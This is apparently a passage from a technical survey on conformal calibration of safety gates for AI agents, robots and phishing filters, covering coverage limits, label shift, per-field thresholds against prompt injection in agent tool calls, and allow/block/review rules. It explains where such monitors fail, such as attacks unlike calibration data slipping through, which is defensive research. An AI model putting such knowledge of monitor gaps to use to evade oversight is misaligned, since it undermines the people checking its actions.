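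### Why no method can cover every input

Dividing inputs into finer and finer groups would lead to a guarantee that, for each individual command in its context, the prediction set contains the true label with 90% probability. To show why a patient would prefer a guarantee about their own case, Barber and colleagues describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

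Vovk proves that a method can guarantee coverage at each input, for every possible distribution, only by giving almost no information. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at each input, yet removes the label "unsafe" more than 10% of the time for inputs in some region. Some part of that region is so small that the calibration set is very unlikely to contain anything from it. Suppose a second distribution is identical to the first except that every input in this small part is unsafe. The calibration data look practically the same under both distributions, so the method still removes "unsafe" there more than 10% of the time. Each removal is now an error, so coverage there is below the guaranteed 90%.

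The method must therefore include "unsafe" in the prediction set at least 90% of the time for practically every input, however harmless, and the same is true of "safe". The average set then contains at least 1.8 of the two labels, so a gate that referred an action to a person whenever the set contained both labels would refer at least 80% of actions.

The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur with positive probability. If agents issue the same command thousands of times, a developer can collect past instances and calibrate on those alone. But with α = 0.05 this requires at least 19 instances of the same input, and most agent actions are not repeated word for word. A developer can also assume that the chance of danger changes smoothly from one input to the next, so that nearby cases carry information about a new one. However, the guarantees of this kind that Barber and colleagues describe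 hold only as the sample grows without limit.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, coverage within every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. They found that, in terms of the width of intervals for numerical predictions, no method can do essentially better than lowering the marginal error rate to α × δ, the wasteful fix described earlier. The requirement is so hard to meet because it includes subgroups that nobody has thought of. Coverage becomes achievable again when the developer lists a limited number of groups in advance, as the Mondrian method requires.

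Ding and colleagues add that coverage at a single input is an odd goal when the input determines the label. For example, a photograph of a dog always has the label "dog". Likewise, a command in its full context is either unsafe or not, so the natural probability to bound is one taken across many unsafe commands.

Because the limit on the miss rate applies to the average over all unsafe actions, a gate can meet it while missing every action of one kind. For example, if attempts to delete backups make up 10% of unsafe actions and the detector gives all of them low risk scores, the gate could let every one through and still meet a 10% limit. A developer who worries about a particular kind of harm therefore has to make it a separate category and find examples of it.

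### When prevalence changes

The share of unsafe actions in a calibration set rarely matches the share in deployment, because developers collect unsafe examples on purpose and the share in deployment can change from week to week. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) studies the case in which the class shares, P(Y), change but the distribution of cases within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same.

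A marginal guarantee does not hold when the class shares change. The method described at the start of the section covered 91.8% of safe actions and no unsafe ones, for 90% coverage overall. If the share of unsafe actions rose from 2% to 10%, overall coverage would drop to 0.9 × 91.8%, or about 83%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found such a loss in a three-class simulation when they changed the shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%.

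Changing the proportion of safe to unsafe actions doesn't affect class-conditional coverage. The unsafe threshold depends only on unsafe calibration cases, and a new unsafe action is still exchangeable with those cases however many safe actions arrive alongside it. If coverage is at least 95% in each class, it is at least 95% overall for any mix of the two.

This helps in practice because a developer can calibrate a gate on 200 unsafe and 200 safe actions and deploy it where one action in 1,000 is unsafe, without knowing the true prevalence. Prevalence is hard to measure accurately because unsafe actions are rare and some go unnoticed.

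Podkopaev and Ramdas also correct the single threshold, by weighting each calibration case by the ratio of its class's new share to its old one. This restores marginal coverage if the ratios are known. In practice the developer has to estimate them, for example from unlabelled cases collected after the change, and the guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples. Even with exact ratios, the bound for each class would still be α/p.

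The number of missed unsafe actions still depends on prevalence. If the 10,000 actions included 1,000 unsafe ones instead of 200, a miss rate of 10% would mean about 100 misses instead of 20. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes within a class, such as a new kind of unsafe action that the detector scores differently.

### Thresholds for the arguments of a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies separate thresholds to individual parts of an agent's action. When an agent calls a tool, it fills in named fields, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page or an incoming message may reasonably influence the body, but it should not decide who receives the email. The paper gives each field a role, such as target (where the action is directed), credential, command or content, and each role has its own threshold and error limit.

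The detector gives each field a risk score based on two similarities. It measures how closely the value resembles the untrusted text the agent has read, subtracts how closely it resembles the user's own request, and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The gate allows a field if the score is no higher than the threshold for its role. A violation is a field whose value untrusted text has changed against the user's wishes. For each role, the researchers choose the highest threshold at which

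(violations allowed in calibration + 1) / (number of calibration fields + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1s are the same correction as in the previous section. The rule comes from conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to limit an expected loss instead of the chance that a prediction set omits the true label. The roles are known groups because the gate can identify which field it is checking.

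The tests used recordings of agents built on six language models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The agents were doing tasks from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections in which some of the text an agent reads contains planted instructions. The researchers split the recordings at random into calibration and test sets and did not run the agents again, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to a blocked field.

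In the InjecAgent test, which used GPT-4o-mini, a single threshold with a 10% limit on violations produced violations in only 2.9% of all fields, but it let through every attacked target field. The overall rate stayed below the limit because it averaged the failures in target fields, the most important role, with the results from many harmless fields. Separate thresholds reduced violations among target fields to zero.

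On AgentDojo, target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so by the α/p bound, a 1% limit for all fields together allows violations in up to about 8% of target fields. The table shows the measured share of attacked target fields that were both violated and allowed, averaged over 20 random splits.

| Model | One threshold | Thresholds by role |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 0.0% |
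| GPT-4o-mini | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The comparison favours the role thresholds because they had a 1% limit for target fields, while the single threshold had a 10% limit for everything. A fairer test gave four versions of the single threshold the same 1% limit for target fields, some with extra weight on risky or rare roles. Each version exceeded the limit for at least one model, with a worst result of 21.2%, while the role thresholds stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%.

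Role thresholds also reduced task completion. Across the six models, agents completed 35.1% of their tasks with no defence and 27.4% with the single threshold, but only 9.9% with role thresholds when the gate rejected any call with a flagged field. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones, where possible, raised completion with role thresholds to 25.2%. Part of the loss comes from small samples. The calibration sets contained between 145 and 531 target fields. At a limit of 1%, the rule allows four violations among 531 fields but none among 145, so a single violation with a low score can greatly lower the threshold.

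Credentials were much rarer. Depending on the model and the split, a calibration set contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, while a 1% limit requires at least 99. The lowest limit that the credential fields alone could support averaged 6.7% for GPT-4o and 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gave them enough fields for a 1% limit. They observed no credential violations, but they note that the guarantee covers only the group as a whole. For GPT-4o, the pooled group appears to have had about 500 fields, of which 8 to 22 were credentials. By the α/p bound, a 1% limit for the group then guarantees only a limit of about 23% to 62% for credentials.

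The limit for a role also depends on how common attacks are, because its denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. This made little difference in the tests, where between 85% and 94% of the target fields were under attack, but attacks would be far rarer in ordinary use. If 1% of target fields were attacked, a gate could let every attack through and still meet a limit of 1%. When the developer wants a limit that holds however common attacks are, Rahman and colleagues recommend calibrating on attacked fields alone, which means defining classes by both role and true label.

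They also warn that fields from the same session may resemble one another. An email with five recipients contributes five target fields that are not independent evidence, so counting them separately can make the calibration set look larger than it is. A developer can avoid this by drawing one field per role from each session, or by treating the whole session as one case that fails if any of its fields does. The main results count every field.

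Some of the results, including the comparison with the four single thresholds, rely on a second score that no deployed gate could use, because it compares each field with the attacker's planted goal. The researchers also used that goal to decide which fields counted as violations, so the score partly duplicates the labels it is meant to predict. It ranks a violated field above an unviolated one 93% of the time, compared with 71% for the score based on the two similarities. Rahman and colleagues treat the second score as an upper limit on how good a detector could be. With a limit of 2% for target fields, both scores kept average violations at or below 0.3% for every model.

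## Gates that bound one kind of error

The Mondrian method tests each action against two thresholds, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". A gate that can only allow or stop an action needs just one of these tests. The developer's choice of test determines which error rate has a guaranteed limit.

In the earlier example, with 39 unsafe calibration actions, 999 safe ones and α = 0.05, an action kept the label "unsafe" if the label's nonconformity score was 0.80 or less, which means a risk score of 0.20 or more. A gate that stops every action that keeps this label misses at most 5% of unsafe actions. The threshold depends only on the 39 unsafe calibration actions.

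The gate could instead stop an action only when the action's prediction set excludes the label "safe". In the example, this happens at risk scores above 0.35, and the gate stops at most 5% of safe actions. A developer who had never seen an unsafe action could compute this threshold from the 999 safe ones. This gate allows an action that scores 0.25, which the first gate stops.

Both rules set a threshold by counting from one end of a sorted list of calibration scores. Let j be α(n + 1) rounded down, where n is the number of cases in the list. The first gate uses the unsafe cases and stops every action that scores at or above the j-th lowest score. The second gate uses the safe cases and stops every action that scores above the j-th highest. In the example, j is 2 for the unsafe list and 50 for the safe list.

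If the list is so short that j is 0, the first gate stops everything and the second stops nothing. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, calibrated 23 language-model judges on halves of a set of 35 violations. A 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 violations, but each half held at most 18, so every judge had to block everything.

### The error without a limit

Neither guarantee limits the other error, which depends on how well the detector separates the two classes. Suppose the risk scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread (before any rescaling to between 0 and 1), and the calibration sets are large. The table shows the false-alarm rate of a gate with a 5% miss rate, for different distances between the two classes' average scores. Because the curves are symmetric, it also shows the miss rate of a gate with a 5% false-alarm rate.

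| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Rate of the other error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.9% |

When the distance between the safe and unsafe score distributions is 0, a gate that catches 95% of unsafe actions also stops 95% of safe ones. Engineers show this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of unsafe actions caught against the share of safe actions stopped, or false-alarm rate. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, and calibration chooses the threshold. Catching the same share of unsafe actions with fewer false alarms requires a better detector.

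Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in a revised version of *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, measured the effect on a robot arm. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice, and a gate halts the motion if a learned model predicts a spill. One version of the model receives only camera images, while the other also receives data from touch sensors. The researchers recorded 50 real spills and used them to set a threshold for each version, with a 12% limit on the miss rate. The camera-only model gave low spill probabilities to many motions that ended in a spill, so its gate had to halt any motion with a predicted probability of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the model with touch.

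In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each gate failed to prevent seven spills (14%), which is consistent with a 12% limit for so few trials. The camera-only gate, which had less information, was far less useful because it halted 41 of 50 motions with an empty bottle, when no spill was possible, while the other gate halted 20.

### A warning system with a limited miss rate

Conformal anomaly detectors in robotics have usually limited false alarms, according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). Luo, Zhao and colleagues limited misses instead in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2023), using a design they first presented at a robotics workshop in 2022.

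The main example is a system that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close. A model forecasts where the nearby cars will be, and the system computes the distance to the nearest one. The calibration set consists of past forecasts, each paired with what the cars then did. A case counts as unsafe if the actual distance fell below a chosen limit.

The predicted distance is low when a situation is dangerous, so its negative can serve as a risk score. With ε (epsilon) in the role of α, the algorithm then works as follows:

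1. From the calibration set, take only the cases that turned out to be unsafe. Call this set A and the number of cases in it |A|.
2. Count the cases in A with a higher risk score than the new case. Call this number N.
3. If any cases in A have the same score as the new case, draw a random whole number U between 0 and the number of ties. Otherwise U is 0.
4. Compute q = (N + U + 1) / (|A| + 1).
5. Warn the driver if q ≤ 1 − ε.

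A high q means nearly all the known unsafe cases looked more dangerous than the new one. With 30 unsafe cases, no ties and ε = 0.05, the system stays silent only if at least 29 of them scored higher.

Luo and colleagues prove that the miss rate is at most

ε + 1 / (1 + |A|).

The proof applies the rank argument within the unsafe class. If the new case is unsafe, N + U is equally likely to take each value from 0 to |A|. With |A| = 30, the system gives no warning for two of the 31 values, so the miss rate is 2/31, or 6.5%, which is below the bound of 8.2%.

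The miss rate exceeds 5% because the algorithm rounds towards silence, whereas the standard conformal formula rounds towards coverage. To limit it to 5%, Luo and colleagues subtract the extra term in advance and run the algorithm with ε = 0.05 − 1/31, or about 0.018. The system then stays silent only if all 30 unsafe cases scored higher than the new case, and the miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%. The standard formula gives the same result.

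The driving tests use real outcomes for calibration. The forecasting model, which the paper calls a simulator, supplies only the score. A poor simulator ranks the cases badly, which causes more false alarms, but the miss rate stays within its limit because the same simulator produced the calibration scores.

### Driving and grasping tests

The driving data came from two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes (952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore) and a Lyft collection (about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each). An existing program called Trajectron++ made the forecasts. Trajectories from the same scene resemble one another, so Luo and colleagues drew one at random from each scene. They averaged the results over 100 random splits into calibration and test data.

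The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The miss rate stayed within the bound and within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε. The false-alarm rate on nuScenes was generally well below 1%.

That low false-alarm rate may be partly due to a broad definition of danger. Each nuScenes calibration set appears to have contained 105 cases, so around half or more of them counted as unsafe, and it is very unlikely that all of these were near-collisions. A system that had to detect only the few real emergencies might well give more false alarms.

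The guarantee covers each new situation separately, so misses can come in clusters. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but that it could matter to a company with a large fleet. It could also matter for an agent that makes many similar attempts in one session.

The paper cites the variance of the miss rate across the 100 splits as evidence against clustering. On the Lyft data with ε = 0.06, this variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce at least that much variation with about 50 unsafe cases each for calibration and testing. But the test data contained only one trajectory per scene, so the experiment could not have detected misses that cluster within a single drive.

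In the second application, the system warns that a robot gripper is about to fail to pick up an object. A neural network predicts the probability that a grasp will succeed, and the system treats a low probability as high risk. With ε = 0.05, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grasps. With ε = 0.1, it missed 10% and gave false alarms on 4%. The dataset consists of synthetic objects, so these results, unlike the driving results, are not based on real outcomes.

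Luo and colleagues then made the score worse by replacing a quarter of its weight with random noise, then half, then all of it. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false-alarm rate rose at each step. With pure noise it was between 90% and 95%, as in the first row of the table above.

### Where the unsafe cases come from

Robots that work well rarely fail, so later systems calibrate on very few failures. In Feldman and colleagues' method, a person watches a robot and ends each run that starts to look unsafe. The detector flags a new state as suspicious if it is close to one where the person stopped an earlier run. About 25 such states can be enough, and they may come from simulated or real runs.

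This detector also makes full conformal prediction practical, which normally requires retraining the detector for every new case. The researchers prove that they can instead compute a single threshold in advance, from the distance between each unsafe state and its nearest unsafe neighbour. Every unsafe example can therefore help both to detect danger and to set the threshold, with none held back for calibration.

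*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to warn test pilots. The pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second, then the other way for a second, in an aircraft whose exact behaviour is unknown. A flight becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches half that of gravity, and the warning has to come a quarter of a second earlier. The monitor uses its last three readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, compares that prediction with known safe and unsafe states, and shows the pilot a p-value for "unsafe". The pilot aborts if the p-value exceeds the chosen miss rate.

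The researchers calibrated the monitor on 50 simulated unsafe flights, with the aircraft's characteristics drawn at random for each flight from an assumed range. They repeated the calibration with ten sets of 50 and tested the monitor on 500 trajectories, and its miss rate stayed below the limit. But the test flights came from the same simulator as the calibration flights, so the experiment could confirm only that the method works when exchangeability holds. For a real aircraft, the limit depends on whether the simulated unsafe flights resemble real ones.

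### Limiting false alarms

Safe examples are usually plentiful, which makes it much easier to limit false alarms. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes a failure monitor for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Its developers calibrate the alarm threshold only on successful runs, so that at most a share α of new successful runs triggers an alarm at any point. The guarantee therefore places no limit on how many failures the monitor misses.

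A limit on false alarms can make a detector too lenient. The robot controller in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) is designed to detect situations unlike those in its training data. A strict version of its calibration limited how often the controller flagged familiar situations, but tended to set the threshold so high that the controller missed many unfamiliar ones.

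The phishing filter from Bista and colleagues also limits false alarms. With α = 0.01, it stops an email only if at most 19 of the 2,000 legitimate calibration emails score at least as high, since (1 + 19)/2,001 is just under 0.01.

They chose to limit this error because it largely determines how much flagged mail people have to check. A security team that processes 50,000 emails a day, nearly all legitimate, has to check about 500 harmless ones if the false-alarm rate is 1%, and about 750 if it is 1.5%.

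Bista and colleagues found that the limit lowered recall much more for some detectors than for others. Recall is the share of malicious emails that the filter catches, or one minus the miss rate. Most of the malicious emails in their collection are spam, and 29% are phishing.

| Detector | Recall, tuned threshold | False alarms, tuned threshold | Recall, conformal threshold | False alarms, conformal threshold |
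|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

All three conformal thresholds kept false alarms below 1%. BERT still caught almost as many malicious emails as before, but GPT-4o went from missing about one in nine to missing more than four in ten. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o as a detector at this limit.

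### Scores with only ten values

GPT-4o lost so much recall because its scores, like Claude's, are coarse. It gave only ten different values, and a threshold cannot separate emails with equal scores, so the filter has only about ten possible settings. One gives 0.1% false alarms and 56.4% recall. The next gives 88.7% recall but 1.5% false alarms, which exceeds the 1% limit. The filter therefore has to use the stricter setting, even though its false alarm rate is far below the limit.

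Claude has only slightly more settings, but one happened to produce 0.8% false alarms, close to the limit. BERT's scores are much finer, so its threshold can be set to give a false-alarm rate close to almost any limit. The next table shows recall on the test emails, with the false-alarm rate in brackets, for conformal thresholds at five limits.

| Limit on false alarms | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
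|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.0%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 0.5% | 99.2% (0.3%) | 72.9% (0.2%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 99.5% (0.6%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (5.2%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 88.7% (1.5%) |
| 10% | 100% (9.7%) | 97.0% (6.0%) | 95.3% (6.7%) |

With coarse scores, a small change in the limit can have no effect or a large one. Raising it from 1% to 5% changed nothing for Claude, while lowering it from 0.5% to 0.1% cut recall from 72.9% to 4.0%. BERT's 5.2% is slightly above its limit of 5%, which can happen with any single calibration set because the guarantee holds on average over many sets.

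To get finer scores from GPT-4o, Bista and colleagues set the model to vary its answers at random, scored each email three times and used the average. Scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, for example, average about 0.87, which lies between two of the original ten values. The averages took 105 different values, and with a 1% limit the filter caught 73.2% of malicious emails at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

Averaging appears to have more than doubled recall compared with a single run with random variation, which caught only 28.5%. The fairer comparison is with the original GPT-4o filter, which had no random variation and caught 56.4%. The single random run caught far fewer malicious emails than that filter despite having more distinct scores (33 versus 10), so more distinct scores alone do not explain the gain. Averaging probably also helped by cancelling some of the noise in the individual answers.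 However, averaging triples the number of model calls, and the developer has to set the procedure before calibration, like any other part of the scorer.

Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall further, to 80.0%, with an average false-alarm rate of 1.1% on the test emails. But the decisions for 17.2% of the emails then depended on a random number.

### Threshold tuning with a guarantee

One could object that all of these methods only tune a threshold, and Bista and colleagues largely agree. Conformal calibration does not change how emails are ranked, so it cannot make a detector better at telling phishing from legitimate mail. Someone who knew the labels of the test emails could pick a threshold that gives exactly the same decisions. Luo and colleagues likewise describe their grasping application as ordinary tuning along an ROC curve, with a guarantee added.

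The developer can justify the threshold before any test labels exist. Under exchangeability, its expected error rate has a known upper limit, whereas a tuned threshold comes only with an estimate of its error rate.

In practice the difference can be small. BERT's tuned threshold also met the 1% limit. If 2% of incoming mail were malicious, the conformal threshold would reduce false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails, but only because it is slightly stricter. A developer could have tightened the tuned threshold by hand.

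Claude's much larger improvement probably comes more from how the conformal rule handles ties than from its finite-sample correction. The rule counts every legitimate email that shares the threshold score, so it rules out a setting that would stop too many legitimate emails. A developer who had measured the false-alarm rate of each of Claude's 11 possible settings on the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would probably have chosen the same one.

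### Choosing which error to limit

Luo and colleagues prioritize avoiding misses because an unnecessary warning may be only an inconvenience, while a missed one can be catastrophic. That priority is reasonable for a gate in front of an agent, but false alarms can also reduce safety by leading reviewers to approve flagged actions by reflex, in which case a low miss rate prevents little harm.

A new style of phishing email cannot raise the false-alarm rate of the filter from Bista and colleagues, because that rate depends only on legitimate mail. It can raise the miss rate, though, and the guarantee would still hold. A limit on the miss rate covers only attacks exchangeable with those in the calibration set, and attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

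The number of examples of each kind often determines which error rate a developer can bound. A developer with thousands of harmless actions and a dozen dangerous ones can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, but cannot guarantee a miss rate of even 5% without stopping everything. The dozen dangerous actions can still give a rough estimate of how many the gate misses. If it allows six of the 12, the gate is a poor safeguard even with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

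## Decisions to allow, block or review

A gate that can refer actions to a person can use both class thresholds at once. It computes the prediction set for each action and follows a fixed rule:

- If only "safe" remains, it allows the action.
- If only "unsafe" remains, it blocks the action.
- If both labels remain, or neither does, it sends the action for review.

Some guards for AI agents already have a middle verdict, between allowing and blocking an action. The guard in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), for example, can execute an agent's action, ask the user or refuse. In a conformal gate, the two calibration thresholds determine which actions receive that middle verdict.

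### Two thresholds on one line

In the earlier example with separate thresholds, an action kept the label "safe" if its risk score was 0.35 or less, and "unsafe" if its score was 0.20 or more. These cutoffs divide the scores into three ranges.

| Risk score | Labels that remain | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | safe | allow |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | safe, unsafe | review |
| Above 0.35 | unsafe | block |

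The middle band has two labels because the ranges of plausible scores for the two classes overlap. Suppose a better detector gives unsafe actions higher scores, so that an action keeps the label "unsafe" only if it scores 0.50 or more, while the cutoff for "safe" stays at 0.35. The ranges no longer overlap, so an action that scores 0.42 keeps neither label. It is too suspicious for "safe" but not suspicious enough for "unsafe".

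The next table shows both situations for the bell-curve scores from the previous section, with large calibration sets and α = 0.05 for each class.

| Distance between the averages, in standard deviations | Labels in the middle band | Safe actions reviewed | Safe actions blocked | Unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both | 31% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | both | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | neither | 4% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

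At a distance of about 3.3, the two cutoffs coincide and the gate reviews nothing. Beyond that, the empty band widens as the detector improves. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) explains that the band appears when the classes are well separated for the requested error rates, so the user could choose stricter ones. At a distance of 4, a developer could put both cutoffs halfway between the averages and get error rates of 2.3% with no review.

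Sadinle and colleagues suggest filling an empty band either with the labels an ordinary classifier gives or by gradually loosening the class thresholds until every case has at least one label. The second method may show that some cases in the band should have both labels. Either way, the prediction sets only gain labels, so coverage within each class cannot fall.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a case sent for review as ambiguous if it has two labels, and as novel, or unlike the known examples of either class, if it has none. This is risky for a gate with a single risk score, where no label means only that the score fell between those typical of the two classes. A new kind of attack could just as easily get a low score, such as 0.05, and be allowed. Detecting novelty requires a nonconformity score that measures how far a case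 is from known examples, such as the distance to its nearest neighbour with the same label. In one of the paper's tests, on a dataset of 1,055 cases, a method of this kind gave a single label to at most about 40% of cases, so a gate using it would have had to send at least about 60% for review.

### Why the miss rate stays within α

As in the previous section, the gate can allow an unsafe action only after removing the label "unsafe", so the limit on misses carries over:

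P(allow | unsafe) ≤ P("unsafe" ∉ C(X) | unsafe) ≤ α_unsafe.

When the middle band has two labels, the first two probabilities are equal. When it has none, some unsafe actions get neither label and go to a person, so the gate allows less than a share α of unsafe actions. This is why the last row of the table shows 0.9% instead of 5%. By the same argument, the gate blocks at most a share α_safe of safe actions.

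Neither α limits the share of actions that the gate sends for review or accounts for what reviewers then decide. At a distance of 2, the gate allows 5% of unsafe actions and sends another 31% for review. If reviewers approved half of the unsafe actions sent to them, about a fifth of all unsafe actions would get through.

### Unsafe actions among the allowed ones

An operator looking at a log of allowed actions often wants to know what share of them are unsafe. This share is different from the miss rate. Suppose a gate with no review option has a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and 2% of actions are unsafe.

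| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Safe actions | 8,820 | 980 | 9,800 |
| All actions | 8,830 | 1,170 | 10,000 |

About 0.11% of the allowed actions are unsafe (10 of 8,830), and about 84% of the blocked ones are safe (980 of 1,170). With p for the prevalence, m for the miss rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is

share of allowed actions that are unsafe = p × m / (p × m + (1 − p) × (1 − f)).

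For a three-way gate, 1 − f becomes the share of safe actions that the gate allows outright. Conformal calibration does not guarantee a minimum for that share, because safe actions can also go to review.

The figure of 0.11% is low largely because only 2% of actions would be unsafe without a gate. If 20% were unsafe, 1.4% of the actions allowed by the same gate would be unsafe, and 30% of the actions it blocked would be safe. A low miss rate also doesn't guarantee that few of the allowed actions are unsafe. At the original 2%, if the gate allowed only 98 of the 9,800 safe actions, the same ten misses would make up 9% of everything it allowed.

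A third quantity is the share of all actions that are both unsafe and allowed, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) limits a similar probability, the chance that a low-compute model used in place of a simulation makes a wrong decision and no simulation checks it. For a safety gate, such a limit is of little use unless it is well below the prevalence of unsafe actions.

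Estimates of reviewers' workload are uncertain even when the error rate has a limit. Bista and colleagues estimate that the conformal threshold avoided 25 false alarms per 10,000 emails with BERT at 2% prevalence, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 43.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the error rate among cases with exactly one label. An empty set is always an error and a set with both labels never is, so the single-label sets account for all the remaining errors:

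error rate among single-label sets = (α − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

If α is 0.05, 1% of the prediction sets are empty and 60% contain one label, then (5% − 1%)/60%, or about 6.7%, of the definite decisions are wrong. A user can estimate this rate without new labels by counting the sets of each size. The formula is exact for a version of the method that breaks ties at random and adds each new case to the calibration data once its label is known. With a fixed calibration set, the formula needs a correction.

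However, this rate combines wrongly allowed and wrongly blocked actions. To calculate it for unsafe actions alone, the user would need to know how many of them received an empty set, which the gate cannot measure. The result would still be the error rate among unsafe actions with a single label, not the share of allowed actions that are unsafe.

### Limiting failures among routed queries

A guarantee that holds on average over all cases can fail on the ones a gate selects. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) shows this for a router that chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one before running either. One method it tests predicts how much worse the cheap model will do on each input, adds a conformal safety margin, and uses the cheap model if the total is within a tolerance. The margin is large enough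 for at least 80% of all inputs. Yet in 57 of 102 settings, the cheap model was worse by more than the tolerance on over 20% of the inputs routed to it.

The router selects inputs with low predicted loss, and for many of these the prediction is too low. A more flexible predictor made the problem worse, raising the share of settings that exceeded the target from 56% to 72%.

Their own method limits the failure rate among routed inputs directly:

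1. Train a gate to score how safe it is to use the cheap model for each input, and score a separate labelled calibration set.
2. For each possible threshold, count the calibration inputs that the gate would route to the cheap model and the failures among them.
3. Compute an upper confidence limit for the failure rate with the Clopper–Pearson formula, a standard method for proportions.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which this limit is at most α. If there is none, route nothing.

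The intended guarantee is that the failure rate among routed inputs is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies the method to language models. The gate sends each query, based on its text, to either Mixtral-8x7B or a version of GPT-4 that costs about 24 times as much per query. Both models date from 2023. A routed query counts as a failure only if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 gets it right. The researchers set δ to 0.1 and compared the method with a threshold tuned on a validation set.

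| Test | Limit on failures | Threshold | Queries sent to Mixtral | Failures among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 30% | conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K | 30% | tuned | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 20% | conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU | 20% | tuned | 92.6% | 19.6% |

Uddin and Bauer regard the GSM8K result as their main finding because the tuned threshold exceeded the failure limit and the conformal one did not. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single random split of the data, and the tuned threshold produced roughly 211 failures on about 1,118 test queries where the limit allowed 200, a difference well within chance. On MMLU, sending every query to Mixtral would have produced a failure rate of about 21.6%, so the limit was easy to meet.

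The method assumes that calibration and deployment cases are exchangeable as a whole, including the mix of safe and unsafe ones. A limit on the share of failures among routed cases is no longer guaranteed if prevalence changes, unlike a limit on the miss rate. A safety gate's calibration set would therefore have to contain unsafe actions at the rate at which they occur in deployment. To show with 90% confidence that at most 0.1% of allowed actions are unsafe, the developer would need at least 2,302 allowed calibration actions, none of them unsafe.

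The detector must also be good enough. Uddin and colleagues derive a condition that, for a safety gate, becomes

(share of safe actions allowed) / (share of unsafe actions allowed) ≥ p × (1 − α) / ((1 − p) × α).

With 2% prevalence and a limit of 0.1%, the ratio has to be at least 20.4. The gate in the worked example allows 90% of safe actions and 5% of unsafe ones, so its ratio is 18, which is slightly too low.

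The threshold search is a weaker point. Uddin and colleagues justify it by fixed-sequence testing, which tries hypotheses in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their search continues past failures until a threshold passes, which gives it more chances to pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer rely on the failure rate falling steadily as the threshold rises. That condition held for more than 99% of steps in their data, and they mention a stricter top-down search that doesn't need it.

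Uddin and colleagues also used δ = 0.1 in their tests. The failure rate exceeded a 10% limit in 7 of 34 settings (21%) and a 5% limit in 36% of settings. They attribute this to small numbers of routed calibration cases and to settings where routing was barely feasible. Sampling noise in the test sets would also push some rates over the limit. These percentages exclude settings in which the method routed nothing, which count as successes under the guarantee. The researchers tried 35 datasets with six tolerances each, so seven failures in all 210 combinations would be 3%. An operator whose gate does route cases may therefore face a risk above δ of exceeding the limit.

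### A guarantee for each action

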